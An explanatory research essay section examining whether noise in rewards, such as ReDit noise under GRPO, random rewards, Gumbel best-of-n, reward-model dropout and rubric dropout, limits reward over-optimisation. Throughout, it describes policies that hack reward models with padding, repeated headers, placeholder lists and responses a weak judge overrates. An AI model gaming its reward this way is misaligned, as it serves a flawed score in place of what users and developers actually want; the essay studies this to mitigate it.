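A spread of 0.5 is what a right-or-wrong reward produces when half the responses are right, and there the noise hardly matters. The last row is very different. Suppose four responses all score 1 and the noise draws are 0.01, −0.02, 0.03 and 0. The advantages come to 0.28, −1.39, 1.39 and −0.28, as large as those of a group with real differences in quality. Draws a thousand times smaller would give the same advantages. (Most code adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so noise far below that constant has little effect.)

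Without noise, a group of equal scores has zero advantages and does not change the policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, notes that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes, and that the DAPO algorithm filters them out. Wei and colleagues credit ReDit's noise with producing "informative, non-zero gradients" in these groups. The gradients are non-zero, but they move the policy at random and carry no information about which response is better, because the noise is equally likely to favour any of the responses.

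A learned reward model rarely gives exact ties, but near-ties are common, and noise could help there. The two earlier groups, one scoring 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06 and the other 1, 2, 3 and 6, have identical advantages without noise. With $\sigma=0.029$, the factor $c$ is 0.54 for the narrow group and above 0.999 for the wide one. Noise therefore reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model barely distinguishes the responses. If those small differences are mostly reward-model error, the policy learns less of it. However, dividing by $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$ instead of $s$ would reduce the influence of these prompts by about the same factor without any randomness. The effect also does almost nothing to limit the exploits that gain the most reward. If one response in sixteen exploits the reward model and scores 2 points above the rest, the group's spread is 0.48 and $c$ is 0.998.

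Standardisation also changes how much the training signal is weakened by random errors from a checker that marks answers right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi write the fraction of the signal that remains as $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the rate at which wrong answers pass and $\rho^-$ the rate at which right answers fail. With 20% errors in each direction, $J$ is 0.6, which matches the shrinkage found earlier for flipped rewards. This fraction is exact if training only subtracts the mean. If training also divides by the standard deviation, the fraction can differ from $J$, because the errors can change the standard deviation too. If half the responses are right, the standard deviation stays at 0.5 and 60% of the signal remains. If one in ten is right, the standard deviation rises from 0.30 to 0.44 and only 41% remains, so hard prompts lose more of the signal.

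### Why a weaker signal acts like a stronger KL penalty

GRPO normally subtracts the KL penalty outside the standardised advantage, so the noise weakens the reward but not the penalty. Suppose that $c$ is the same for every prompt, and write $\hat r$ for the reward as training would scale it without noise. The objective becomes

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}=c\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat r]-\frac{\beta}{c}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right).$$

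The $c$ in front rescales the whole objective without changing which policy is best, so the best policy under noise is the one for a KL weight of $\beta/c$. At $c=0.87$, a weight of 0.1 acts like 0.115, and at $c=0.5$ it acts like 0.2. In the earlier example with two responses, a weight of 0.2 would lower the odds in favour of the bad response from 7.4:1 to 2.7:1 and raise the average gold score from 0.12 to 0.27.

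Standardised noise can thus reduce over-optimisation, but a larger $\beta$ can do the same without adding variance. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty helped the gold score no more than stopping early did. Any benefit beyond that of a larger $\beta$ would have to come from the differences in $c$ between prompts, which restrain the policy most where the scores are close together. If the developer instead subtracts the KL penalty from each score before standardising, the division shrinks the score and the penalty equally, so their balance stays the same.

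Without a KL penalty, a smaller $c$ mainly slows learning, which still lowers the final result if training stops after a fixed number of steps. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the studies they survey that random errors mostly delay learning, but lower final accuracy under a fixed budget or a KL penalty. One of those studies, by El Mansouri and colleagues, used both a fixed budget and a KL penalty, and random flips of the reward lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Those runs also left out clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points, so the noise did not cause the whole loss.

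The effect of noise on training speed also depends on the optimiser. Most developers use Adam for language models. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. Halving every gradient therefore leaves Adam's steps unchanged. Noise in standardised scores doesn't scale down every gradient equally, because it shrinks the signal but leaves the advantages at full size. Suppose the gradient for one weight averages 0.1 and varies between batches with a standard deviation of 1. Adam's average step is then about 0.1 times the learning rate. If noise halves the average gradient and the variation stays at 1, the average step halves too. If the batches were so large that the variation was only 0.01, halving the average gradient would barely change the average step.

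Adam cannot undo the change in the effective KL weight in either case, because it rescales only the sum of the reward and KL gradients. If the reward pushes a parameter up by 0.6 and the KL penalty pulls it down by 0.3, the net push is 0.3 upwards. Halving the reward's push makes the net push zero, and rescaling cannot restore it.

### Clipping and training on random rewards

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of responses, and the batch becomes less representative of the policy's current output as the policy changes. Clipping limits this change. For each token (a word or part of a word), the algorithm compares the current probability with the probability at the time of sampling. The token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than a fixed fraction, usually 20%, if the advantage is positive, or fallen by more than that fraction if the advantage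 is negative.

This clipping rule affects common and rare tokens differently. For a token with probability 0.85, clipping stops downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.68, but it would stop upward pushes only above 1.02, which no probability can reach. A token with probability 0.02 can reach both limits, at 0.016 and 0.024. If random advantages push every token up and down equally often, clipping removes some of the common token's downward pushes and none of its upward ones. The average update therefore favours what the policy already tended to write, even though the average advantage is zero.

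In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train language models on mathematics problems with purely random rewards. Each response received 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. After 300 steps, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers instead added 29.1 points. Rewarding responses at random with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also brought gains of 15 to 20 points, after a period of fluctuation with no clear trend. A probability of zero changed nothing because every advantage was then zero.

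Random rewards can still produce large advantages. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that when rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely and groups contain 16 responses, the average absolute advantage is 0.967. Dividing by the group's spread keeps the updates at full strength even though the rewards contain no information.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model's tendency to write Python code in its answers, even though it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, against about a third of the answers without code. Under random rewards, the share with code rose gradually to 95.6%. Other models lacked a useful tendency of this kind, and random rewards generally did nothing for the Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only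 after about 100 steps.

Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping was responsible by removing its effect in three ways: switching it off in the code, enlarging the mini-batches, and sampling fewer responses at a time. The last two leave only one update per batch, so the new and old probabilities are equal when the gradient is computed. None of these runs reproduced the rise in accuracy and code use within 650 steps, and further runs with different random seeds went up or down by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, and proposed clipping as the explanation in the revised version of February 2026.

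Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found partial support for this. They also trained a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model on random rewards, and compared GRPO with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the policy gradient more closely. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other responses in the group and does not standardise or clip. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under both RLOO and REBEL, as the theory predicts. It rose only when the rewards were correct. GRPO with random rewards improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. In a simple task with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely under the starting policy, while the plain policy gradient did not. These results confirm that GRPO's extra steps can turn noise into a bias, but they cast doubt on whether the bias reliably improves accuracy.

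Chen and colleagues argue that clipping did not cause the gains. When they repeated the experiment with Shao and colleagues' settings, clipping was active on at most 0.2% of tokens. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. The group also calculates that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But this ratio compares average absolute sizes, and under random rewards the unclipped part changes sign from one response to the next and largely cancels. A much smaller correction that keeps the same sign could therefore still add up. The runs are better evidence, but they conflict with Shao and colleagues' unclipped runs, and both groups saw large differences between repeated runs.

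As an alternative to the clipping explanation, Chen and colleagues propose that models gain from random rewards when they already answer most training questions correctly. They calculate how much total advantage the correct responses in a group lose when marking is random. For $n_c$ correct responses out of $G$, the average loss is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, which is 4 for eight correct out of sixteen and 1.75 for fourteen. But correct marking would have given these responses the same total advantage, so on average random marking removes the whole signal in both cases. The calculation explains why stronger models fluctuate less, as Chen and colleagues observed, but not why they would improve.

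The benchmark may account for much of the effect. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, both rates were zero, which suggests that the Qwen model's training data included the older problems. When they trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic instead, correct rewards helped, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. They also found that the official chat template had lowered the model's starting accuracy on MATH-500, and that much of the apparent improvement was a return to the accuracy it had without the template.

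Chen and colleagues reply that random rewards also improved a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs, but did not produce similar gains in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated. Contamination is therefore not enough to produce the effect. It may still be necessary, because they report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama model's base and its teacher.

None of these experiments used a learned reward, so they don't measure over-optimisation, but they do affect how to interpret experiments that add noise to a useful reward. If a Qwen mathematics model improves in such an experiment, the cause could be the algorithm's response to randomness, recall of the test problems or recovery of suppressed accuracy. Researchers need a run with purely random rewards, and preferably a model from another family, before they can conclude that the model improved because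 the noise masked errors in the reward.

### A curved function after the noise

Developers often transform a reward model's score before training on it. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) subtract the score of a reference response and pass the difference $z$ through the sigmoid function $f(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Noise added after such a transform still cancels in the plain policy gradient, but noise added before it doesn't, because the function is curved.

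At $z=2$, the sigmoid gives 0.88. Add noise that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the policy receives either 0.95 or 0.73, which averages 0.84. The unlucky draw costs more than the lucky one gains because the curve is flattening. This is a case of Jensen's inequality: where a function is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, the average of its values is below its value at the average. Where it is convex, or bends upwards, the inequality reverses. At $z=-2$, the same noise raises the average reward from 0.12 to 0.16. For small noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a smooth function,

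$$\mathbb{E}[f(z+\varepsilon)]\approx f(z)+\tfrac12 f''(z)\,\sigma^2,$$

where $f''$ is the second derivative, negative where the curve is concave. Bishop's penalty comes from the same kind of expansion, with the noise again passing through a curved function.

If $f$ is increasing, noise of the same size on every response cannot change their order. For any given draw, the response with the higher original score still gets the higher reward, so its average reward is higher too. Noise that grows with the reward model's uncertainty can change the order. Take the earlier two responses, with a proxy score of 1 for the good one and 1.2 for the bad one, and suppose only the bad one's score is uncertain. Without noise, the sigmoid gives them rewards of 0.73 and 0.77. Adding noise of +1.5 or −1.5 to only the bad response's score lowers its average reward to 0.68, so the policy learns to write the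 good one. Adding that noise to both scores gives averages of 0.65 and 0.68, so the bad response still has the higher average reward.

For one transform, the penalty has an exact form. Let $f(r)=-e^{-ar}$ with $a>0$, which rises ever more slowly, and let the noise be normally distributed. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-a(r+\varepsilon)}\big]=-e^{-a\left(r-a\sigma^2/2\right)}.$$

On average, the policy is rewarded as if the developer had subtracted $a\sigma^2/2$ from the score. With $a=1$ and $\sigma=1$, a score of 1.2 counts as 0.7, which is less than a score of 1 with no uncertainty. This penalty could reduce over-optimisation if the reward model's uncertainty is higher for the responses it overrates. Picking a random member of an ensemble to give the score would add this kind of noise automatically, because the choice of member affects the score more when the members disagree more. It would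 again fail to correct an error that all the members share.

Fu and colleagues point out that $z$ starts near zero, where the sigmoid is almost straight and noise has little average effect. As the policy's scores rise, $z$ moves into the concave part of the curve, and noise increasingly lowers the average reward, which might help. However, if the policy's answers score below the reference, the curve is convex and uncertainty would raise the average reward.

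Noise works less well with a hard ceiling on the score, which Fu and colleagues also test. With a ceiling of 5, original scores of 5 and 5.5 both count as 5, so the policy gains nothing by raising its score from 5 to 5.5. Adding noise of ±1 before applying the ceiling changes the averages to 4.5 and 4.75, which restores part of the incentive that the ceiling was meant to remove.

Even where a penalty on uncertainty would help, the developer can apply it without noise. Fu and colleagues prove that, among all random or fixed rewards that average to their own reward $f(z)$ for each response, using $f(z)$ itself gives the policy gradient the lowest variance. For example, a reward of 1 with probability $f(z)$ and 0 otherwise has the same average, but at $z=0$ it adds a variance of 0.25 to every reward. The same reasoning applies when noise is added before a curved function. If the developer can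 calculate the average reward, or estimate it from many draws, training on that average keeps the penalty and removes most or all of the randomness.

### Do noisy updates favour flat optima?

Another argument for noise is that the variance it adds to the gradient, which the previous section treated only as a drawback, can help. According to this argument, a policy that exploits the reward model sits on a narrow peak of the training objective, where a small change in its weights would lose the high score. Noisy updates keep perturbing the weights, so training should leave narrow peaks and settle on broad ones. If behaviour on broad peaks scores well because it is good, and not because of the reward model's errors, the noise will have reduced over-optimisation.

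The earlier variance calculation shows that the noise disturbs the weights in policy-gradient training. For any smooth objective, calculus shows that this disturbance does more harm at a narrow peak. If $\theta$ is a peak with curvature $-k$ along one direction, and the weights jitter around it in that direction with variance $v$, the average objective falls by about $kv/2$. Suppose a sharp peak has height 1 and curvature −100, and a flatter one has height 0.95 and curvature −1. Jitter with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the average to about 0.5 on the sharp peak, but only to about 0.945 on the flatter one.

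This comparison doesn't show that training will move from the sharp peak to the flat one. The belief that it will comes from supervised learning, where models describe how the random choice of training examples drives the weights out of sharp regions, and experiments show that flatter solutions often do better on new data. Those models depend on how strong the noise is in different places, which in policy training depends on the policy itself. In the two-response example, reward noise contributes a variance of $\sigma^2p(1-p)$ to each gradient sample, where $p$ is the probability of the good response. This is $0.25\sigma^2$ at $p=0.5$, but only about $0.01\sigma^2$ once the policy produces the bad response 99% of the time. The noise is therefore weakest when the policy has settled on the exploit, which is when it would be most useful. A KL penalty would keep the policy less deterministic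 and preserve more of the noise.

A theorem of Chen and colleagues comes closest to describing the average effect of random rewards on a policy. It concerns entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. They analyse one unclipped update of size $\eta$ with random 0-or-1 rewards and find an average change in entropy of about

$$-\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,\Phi\,\eta^2,$$

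where $\Phi$ depends on how lopsided the policy already is. The usual first-order calculation predicts no change, but the squared term survives because entropy is a curved function of the probabilities. For two possible outputs, entropy falls on average if the likelier one has a probability below 0.824 and rises if it is above that. An undecided policy therefore tends to commit itself at random, whereas a strongly committed one loosens. (Their update divides each token's advantage by its probability, which keeps the noise strong for rare tokens. The plain gradient in the two-response example doesn't.) Loosening might weaken the hold of an exploit, but it would equally weaken a good habit, and the theorem contains no measure of quality that could separate the two.

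The last step, from a flat peak to a higher gold score, is also unproved. An exploit can be narrow because it works for only a few odd responses or because only a few settings of the weights produce it, and these are different properties. Many kinds of text easily satisfy a reward model's preference for long answers, and a policy can probably produce padding under a wide range of weights, so this exploit could sit on a broad peak. Experiments that explicitly penalise steep gradients, discussed later with the other remedies, test the link between flatness and quality more directly than adding random noise does.

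### Picking the best of several noisy scores

Noise affects best-of-n even without training. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The response with the highest proxy score is probably one that the reward model scores too highly, and the overestimate tends to grow as more responses compete. Adding noise to the scores gives every response another chance to be selected by luck.

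Suppose that gold scores and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score is their sum, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt2$. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the highest proxy score in best-of-16 averages $1.77\sqrt2$, or 2.50. As in the earlier calculation with equal variances, half of that comes from the gold score, so the winner's gold score averages 1.25. If we add independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to each proxy score, the winner's noisy score averages $1.77\sqrt3$, or 3.06. A third of that comes from the gold score, which therefore averages 1.02. Best-of-8 without noise achieves almost the same gold score, 1.01, so adding the noise is about as harmful as discarding half the samples.

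That example contains no over-optimisation, since the gold score keeps rising with $n$. Suppose instead that a pool of 16 contains fifteen equally good responses and one exploit that the reward model scores 2 points higher. Best-of-n always picks the exploit. If the developer first adds Gumbel noise with scale 1 (its distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right) to each score, best-of-n picks the exploit only 33% of the time. A random choice would pick it 6% of the time.

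The Gumbel distribution makes this easy to calculate, because adding such noise and taking the maximum is the same as softmax sampling, in which each response is chosen with probability proportional to $e^{r_i}$. A Gumbel variable $g$ with scale 1 is below $t$ with probability $e^{-e^{-t}}$. It follows that $e^{-g}$ exceeds $u$ with probability $e^{-u}$, the rule for the waiting time of an event that happens once per unit of time on average. Define $T_i=e^{-(r_i+g_i)}=e^{-r_i}e^{-g_i}$. This is a waiting time for an event with rate $e^{r_i}$, and the response with the highest noisy score is the one with the shortest waiting time. The chance that response $i$ comes first is the chance that its event happens at some time $t$ and no other has happened by then:

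$$\int_0^\infty e^{r_i}e^{-te^{r_i}}\prod_{j\neq i}e^{-te^{r_j}}\,dt=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

The exploit wins with probability $e^2/(e^2+15)$, or 33%. With noise of scale $\tau$, each score $r_i$ in the formula becomes $r_i/\tau$. The exploit then wins 78% of the time at a scale of 0.5 and 15% of the time at a scale of 2.

Khalaf and colleagues study this selection rule under the name soft best-of-n. It approaches a random pick as the noise grows and ordinary best-of-n as the noise shrinks. With a very large pool, it also approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty, because the responses come from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the selection weights them by $e^{r/\tau}$. The scale of the noise then plays the role of $\beta$. Adding Gumbel noise in best-of-n is therefore another way to apply the usual penalty, and a developer can get the same result by sampling from the softmax directly.

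In the pool with fifteen equal responses, a random pick would beat any amount of noise, because the scores contain no useful information. In a mixed pool, moderate noise can beat both a random pick and no noise. Suppose one exploit scores 3 with a gold score of 0, seven good responses score 2 with a gold score of 1, and eight poor responses score 0 with a gold score of 0. Best-of-n picks the exploit and gets a gold score of 0, while a random pick averages 0.44. With Gumbel noise of scale 1, the good responses win 65% of the time, so the average gold score is 0.65. The noise helps because the exploit leads the good responses by only 1 point, while they lead the poor ones by 2. If the exploit had scored 6, it would have won 87% of the time with the same noise, and a random pick would have been better.

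## Has noise stopped over-optimisation in language and image models?

Noise has mostly not stopped over-optimisation in the experiments that come closest to testing this. Small independent noise raised accuracy on mathematics problems, but the policies showed no over-optimisation for the noise to prevent. Very strong dropout in an image reward model did not prevent collapse. Hiding a random part of a grading rubric at each training step kept gold scores higher late in training, although in the worst case they still fell far below their peak.

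### Noise on right-or-wrong rewards

ReDit, the method of Wei and colleagues, adds the simplest form of independent noise. For each prompt, the policy writes four responses and fixed rules score them. The code then adds a separate random number to each score, and GRPO computes the advantages from the noisy scores. The random numbers come from either a uniform distribution between $-a$ and $a$ or a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, $a/\sqrt3$. In most runs, $a$ is 0.05 times the maximum reward. For example, a correct answer to a school-level problem earns 2 points, so uniform noise changes that score by at most 0.1.

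Wei and colleagues meant the method to stabilise gradients, not to limit over-optimisation, since they regard rule-based rewards as safe from reward hacking. The gradient vanishes when all four responses get the same score, and it can spike when a few responses suddenly become correct.

Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they used a version that accepts images for the geometry problems. They trained it with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three test sets after 9,000 steps. GSM8K has school-level word problems, MATH has harder competition problems, and Geometry3K has problems with diagrams.

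| Test set | Problems | Before training | GRPO | With Gaussian noise | With uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 84.91 | 89.07 | 90.46 | 90.76 |
| MATH | 5,003 | 39 | 48.01 | 52.55 | 51.96 |
| Geometry3K | 601 | 40.43 | 43.10 | 44.67 | 44.36 |

(The paper's summary table has the two noisy GSM8K figures the other way round.) The noisy runs also learned faster. On GSM8K, the policy trained with uniform noise reached 89.16% after 1,000 steps, slightly above what plain GRPO reached after 9,000.

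The tables give one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs, but the error due to the choice of test problems can be estimated. If the two test results are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.2 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MATH and 2.9 on Geometry3K. The true figures are probably somewhat smaller, because both policies answer the same problems. The gain on MATH is well beyond this error, the gain on Geometry3K could easily be chance, and the gain on GSM8K is borderline by itself.

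The GSM8K result looks better with the other models included. Because random rewards alone can improve Qwen models, Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama and two Mistral models. The better of the two kinds of noise beat plain GRPO by 2.2 to 3.5 points on all four. It also added 1.6 to 1.8 points when they replaced GRPO with another policy-gradient algorithm (DAPO, Dr. GRPO or REINFORCE++). Dr. GRPO does not divide by the spread of the group's rewards, so the gain cannot depend entirely on that division. The tables include no control run with purely random rewards.

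### How much noise was best?

Wei and colleagues varied $a$ on GSM8K, with these accuracies after 1,000 and 9,000 steps:

| $a$ | Gaussian, 1,000 | Gaussian, 9,000 | Uniform, 1,000 | Uniform, 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 85.70 | 89.07 | 85.70 | 89.07 |
| 0.01 | 85.97 | 89.54 | 85.67 | 89.09 |
| 0.02 | 86.40 | 90.14 | 85.44 | 89.53 |
| 0.05 | 89.02 | 90.46 | 89.16 | 90.76 |
| 0.1 | 87.64 | 90.07 | 88.17 | 89.61 |
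| 0.3 | 87.87 | 89.46 | 87.49 | 88.78 |
| 0.5 | 86.81 | 88.95 | 86.73 | 87.87 |

At $a=0.5$, both kinds of noise end below plain GRPO. This is roughly what one would expect, since the noise makes up a quarter of the squared advantages on a prompt where half the answers are right, and more on other prompts.

The results at the other end of the table are harder to explain. A policy that gets 90% of problems right will get all four attempts right on about two thirds of prompts or more, so many groups have tied rewards and differ only in the noise. GRPO rescales the noise in those groups to full size, so $a=0.01$ should work as well as $a=0.05$. But on GSM8K, $a=0.01$ did almost nothing in the first 1,000 steps, while $a=0.05$ added more than 3 points.

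One possible reason is that the GSM8K reward deducts 0.001 for each stray character after the answer. If four correct responses differ only in stray characters, plain GRPO turns that difference into full-sized advantages. Noise at $a=0.05$ would usually mask the deduction for a few stray characters, and noise at $a=0.01$ would mask it less well. The noise would then be hiding an unimportant feature of the reward, but this is a guess, and it cannot explain the gain on MATH, where the reward had no such deduction. Variation between runs could also explain much of the difference between rows.

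Two other remedies for the gradient problem did little in the same setting. Training that replaced tied groups with newly sampled prompts ended at 88.01%, and training that capped the size of the gradient ended at 88.57%, against 88.21% for plain GRPO in that comparison. Strangely, filling tied groups with random numbers worked better than discarding them. The proof that noise leaves the average gradient unchanged does not explain this, nor does the paper's argument, discussed in the section on signal quality, that more variable rewards speed up learning.

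### The same noise on a learned reward

In one of ReDit's control experiments, Wei and colleagues replaced the rule-based reward with a reward model trained on human preferences, which scored each response between 0 and 1, and added their noise to that score. After 9,000 steps, GSM8K accuracy was 88.21% without noise, 88.12% with Gaussian noise and 88.63% with uniform noise. They report no discernible effect on speed or final accuracy, and conclude that ReDit helps only when the reward takes a few discrete values. If ReDit's benefit comes from groups of responses with tied rewards, noise should have little effect here, because continuous scores rarely tie exactly.

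This is weak evidence about over-optimisation. Test accuracy is a reasonable gold score here, because the answer key does not depend on the reward model. But accuracy was highest at the last checkpoint in all three runs, so 9,000 steps of training had not caused any over-optimisation that noise could have prevented. To test whether noise helps, the run without noise would have to continue until accuracy fell, or use a reward model weak enough for accuracy to fall sooner.

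The baseline may also be wrong. The nine accuracies listed for the reward model without noise match, to two decimal places, those that another table in the paper lists for plain GRPO in the comparison with gradient capping. Two separate runs with different rewards would not agree this closely at every checkpoint, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. If the error is in the reward model's row, the experiment has no known baseline. Even so, two noisy runs on a learned reward reached 88.12% and 88.63%, so noise of this size did not stop the policy from learning.

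### Dropout in an image reward model

The image test dates from 2023 and used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now several generations old. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, from Google DeepMind, introduced a training method called DRaFT. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random static and removing a little of it at each step, with 50 steps in this case. DRaFT calculates how the reward would change with each pixel of the finished image, traces that effect back through the sampling steps, and adjusts the model's weights to increase the reward. Because it differentiates the reward model, it needs far fewer samples than the policy gradient. It maximised one reward more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement-learning method.

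That reward was the LAION aesthetic predictor, a learned model that rates images from 1 to 10. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals. The images improved at first, but with further training the generator collapsed and produced very similar images with high scores. The researchers call this reward hacking and attribute it to deficiencies in the reward.

Jena and colleagues reported a year later that the DRaFT researchers had also tried dropout rates above 0.95 in the reward model, and the generator still collapsed. At those rates, fewer than one in twenty of the units subject to dropout are active each time the model scores an output, so the reward is extremely noisy. The failure is consistent with the averaging proof, in which dropout only replaces one fixed reward with another.

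The test looked for collapse, which is a loss of variety, and did not measure whether dropout protected the quality of individual images. Jena and colleagues' own DRaFT runs, which had no dropout, show one way this might be measured. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL on two models of human preference, PickScore and HPSv2, then used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to measure how well the images matched their prompts. The trained models consistently scored lower than the models they started from, partly because training made images more cartoon-like, even when the prompt asked for a photo. The CLIP score thus fell while the training reward rose, which is much closer than collapse to over-optimisation as Gao and colleagues defined it. Repeating these runs with dropout and tracking the CLIP score would be a fairer test than looking for collapse.

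One variant of DRaFT, DRaFT-LV, adds noise to the reward model's input, which is closer to the case Bishop analysed. It makes two copies of the finished image, adds a little noise to each, has the generator remove the noise, and scores the results. This is meant to average out variation in the gradient, and it roughly doubled training speed for about 10% more computation. It did not prevent collapse, which the paper reports generally for the methods it compares. But the added noise is only as strong as in the last step of image generation, where noise is weakest, so a blurring effect like Bishop's would have been small.

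### Hiding part of the rubric

The best evidence that randomness in the reward can help comes from training with rubrics. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers often write a list of weighted criteria for each prompt and have a language model judge which ones a response meets. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, hid a random part of the list at each training step. Let $V$ be the set of criteria still visible at this step, $w_k$ the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ the judge's verdict on it (1 if met, 0 if not). The reward is the share of the visible weight that the response earns:

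$$\text{reward}=\frac{\sum_{k\in V}w_k\,s_k}{\sum_{k\in V}w_k}.$$

When every criterion is visible, the reward is the ordinary rubric score. The method hides a fraction $f$ of the criteria but always keeps at least three. At each step, it draws one mask per prompt and applies it to all 16 responses, because scores based on different subsets of the criteria would not be comparable.

Suppose a rubric has four criteria with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1. One response meets the first and third, and another meets the second and fourth. On the full rubric they score 0.6 and 0.4. If the mask hides the first criterion, they score 0.2 and 0.8. A mask shared by both responses can therefore change the difference between their scores, unlike a shared offset, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

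Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical or science prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. The rubrics had nearly 30 criteria on average. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on prompts and rubrics it had not trained on, from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The training judge graded the responses to give the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the same responses to give the gold score. Although the training judge is a general language model following a rubric, it makes patterned errors much as a reward model fitted to comparisons does.

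Without dropout, the policies clearly over-optimised. The 8-billion-parameter medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Responses late in training were full of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on science they all reached the length limit.

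Dropout reduced the decline. These are average gold scores over steps 400 to 600, in per cent:

| Domain and model size | No dropout | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

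The largest gain is 7.0 points, for the 8B science policy with half the criteria hidden, and the smallest is zero. That policy's gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, and 18.0 points with 30% hidden. Dropout removed between a sixth and a quarter of the fall.

The extra gold score came mainly from criteria about substance. At step 600 on science, with half the criteria hidden, the 8B policy met 55.9% of the criteria that required a comparison, against 41.9% without dropout. On medical prompts, it met 44.0% of the criteria about considering the patient's context, against 31.3% without dropout. Scores on communication hardly changed. Dropout also reduced what Yang and colleagues call overclaim, the share of all criteria that the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected. On science, it fell from 37.3% to 29.5%.

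### How reliable are the gains?

Every figure in that table comes from a single training run, except the one for the 4B medical policy with half the criteria hidden, which Yang and colleagues trained twice. The first run scored 26.2% and the second 23.1%, slightly below the 23.2% of the only run without dropout. The difference between these two runs, which had identical set-ups, is larger than any medical gain in the table. The two largest science gains are about twice as big, but nobody repeated a science run, so the run-to-run variation in science is unknown.

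The same problem affects the choice of dropout rate. In a sweep on the 8B medical policy, the late gold score was 28.2% with no criteria hidden, 28.7% with 20% hidden, 29.2% with 30%, 28.5% with 40%, 30.1% with 50% and 27.7% with 60%. Yang and colleagues recommend hiding 30% to 50%, but the scores span only 2.4 points, so repeated runs could easily change their order.

A second version of the method, Block Dropout, provides more support. It puts criteria with similar wording into blocks and hides each block as a unit, because rubrics often state one requirement several times in different words. If four criteria all reward a tidy layout and each is hidden independently half the time, all four are hidden together only one time in sixteen, so a template that satisfies them nearly always earns some reward. On logged science responses, hiding half the criteria independently removed only about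 20% of the variation in reward within a group, because the remaining criteria carried much of the same information. Yang and colleagues estimate that hiding blocks removes about 30%.

In the main comparison, Block Dropout beat independent dropout in all six combinations of domain and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is for the 4B medical policy and uses the later of two runs for each method. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored lower than independent dropout, 25.1% against 26.2%. Averaged over both pairs of runs, its gain is less than one point.

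The comparison with no dropout is more convincing. Adding the reported differences to the figures in the table shows Block Dropout ahead in all six combinations, by 1.9 to 8.5 points. It is also ahead in the repeated medical run. If the method had no effect, it would lead in all six combinations by chance about once in 64 tries. This is decent evidence that hiding criteria helps on average, but it gives little indication of how much to expect in any particular run.

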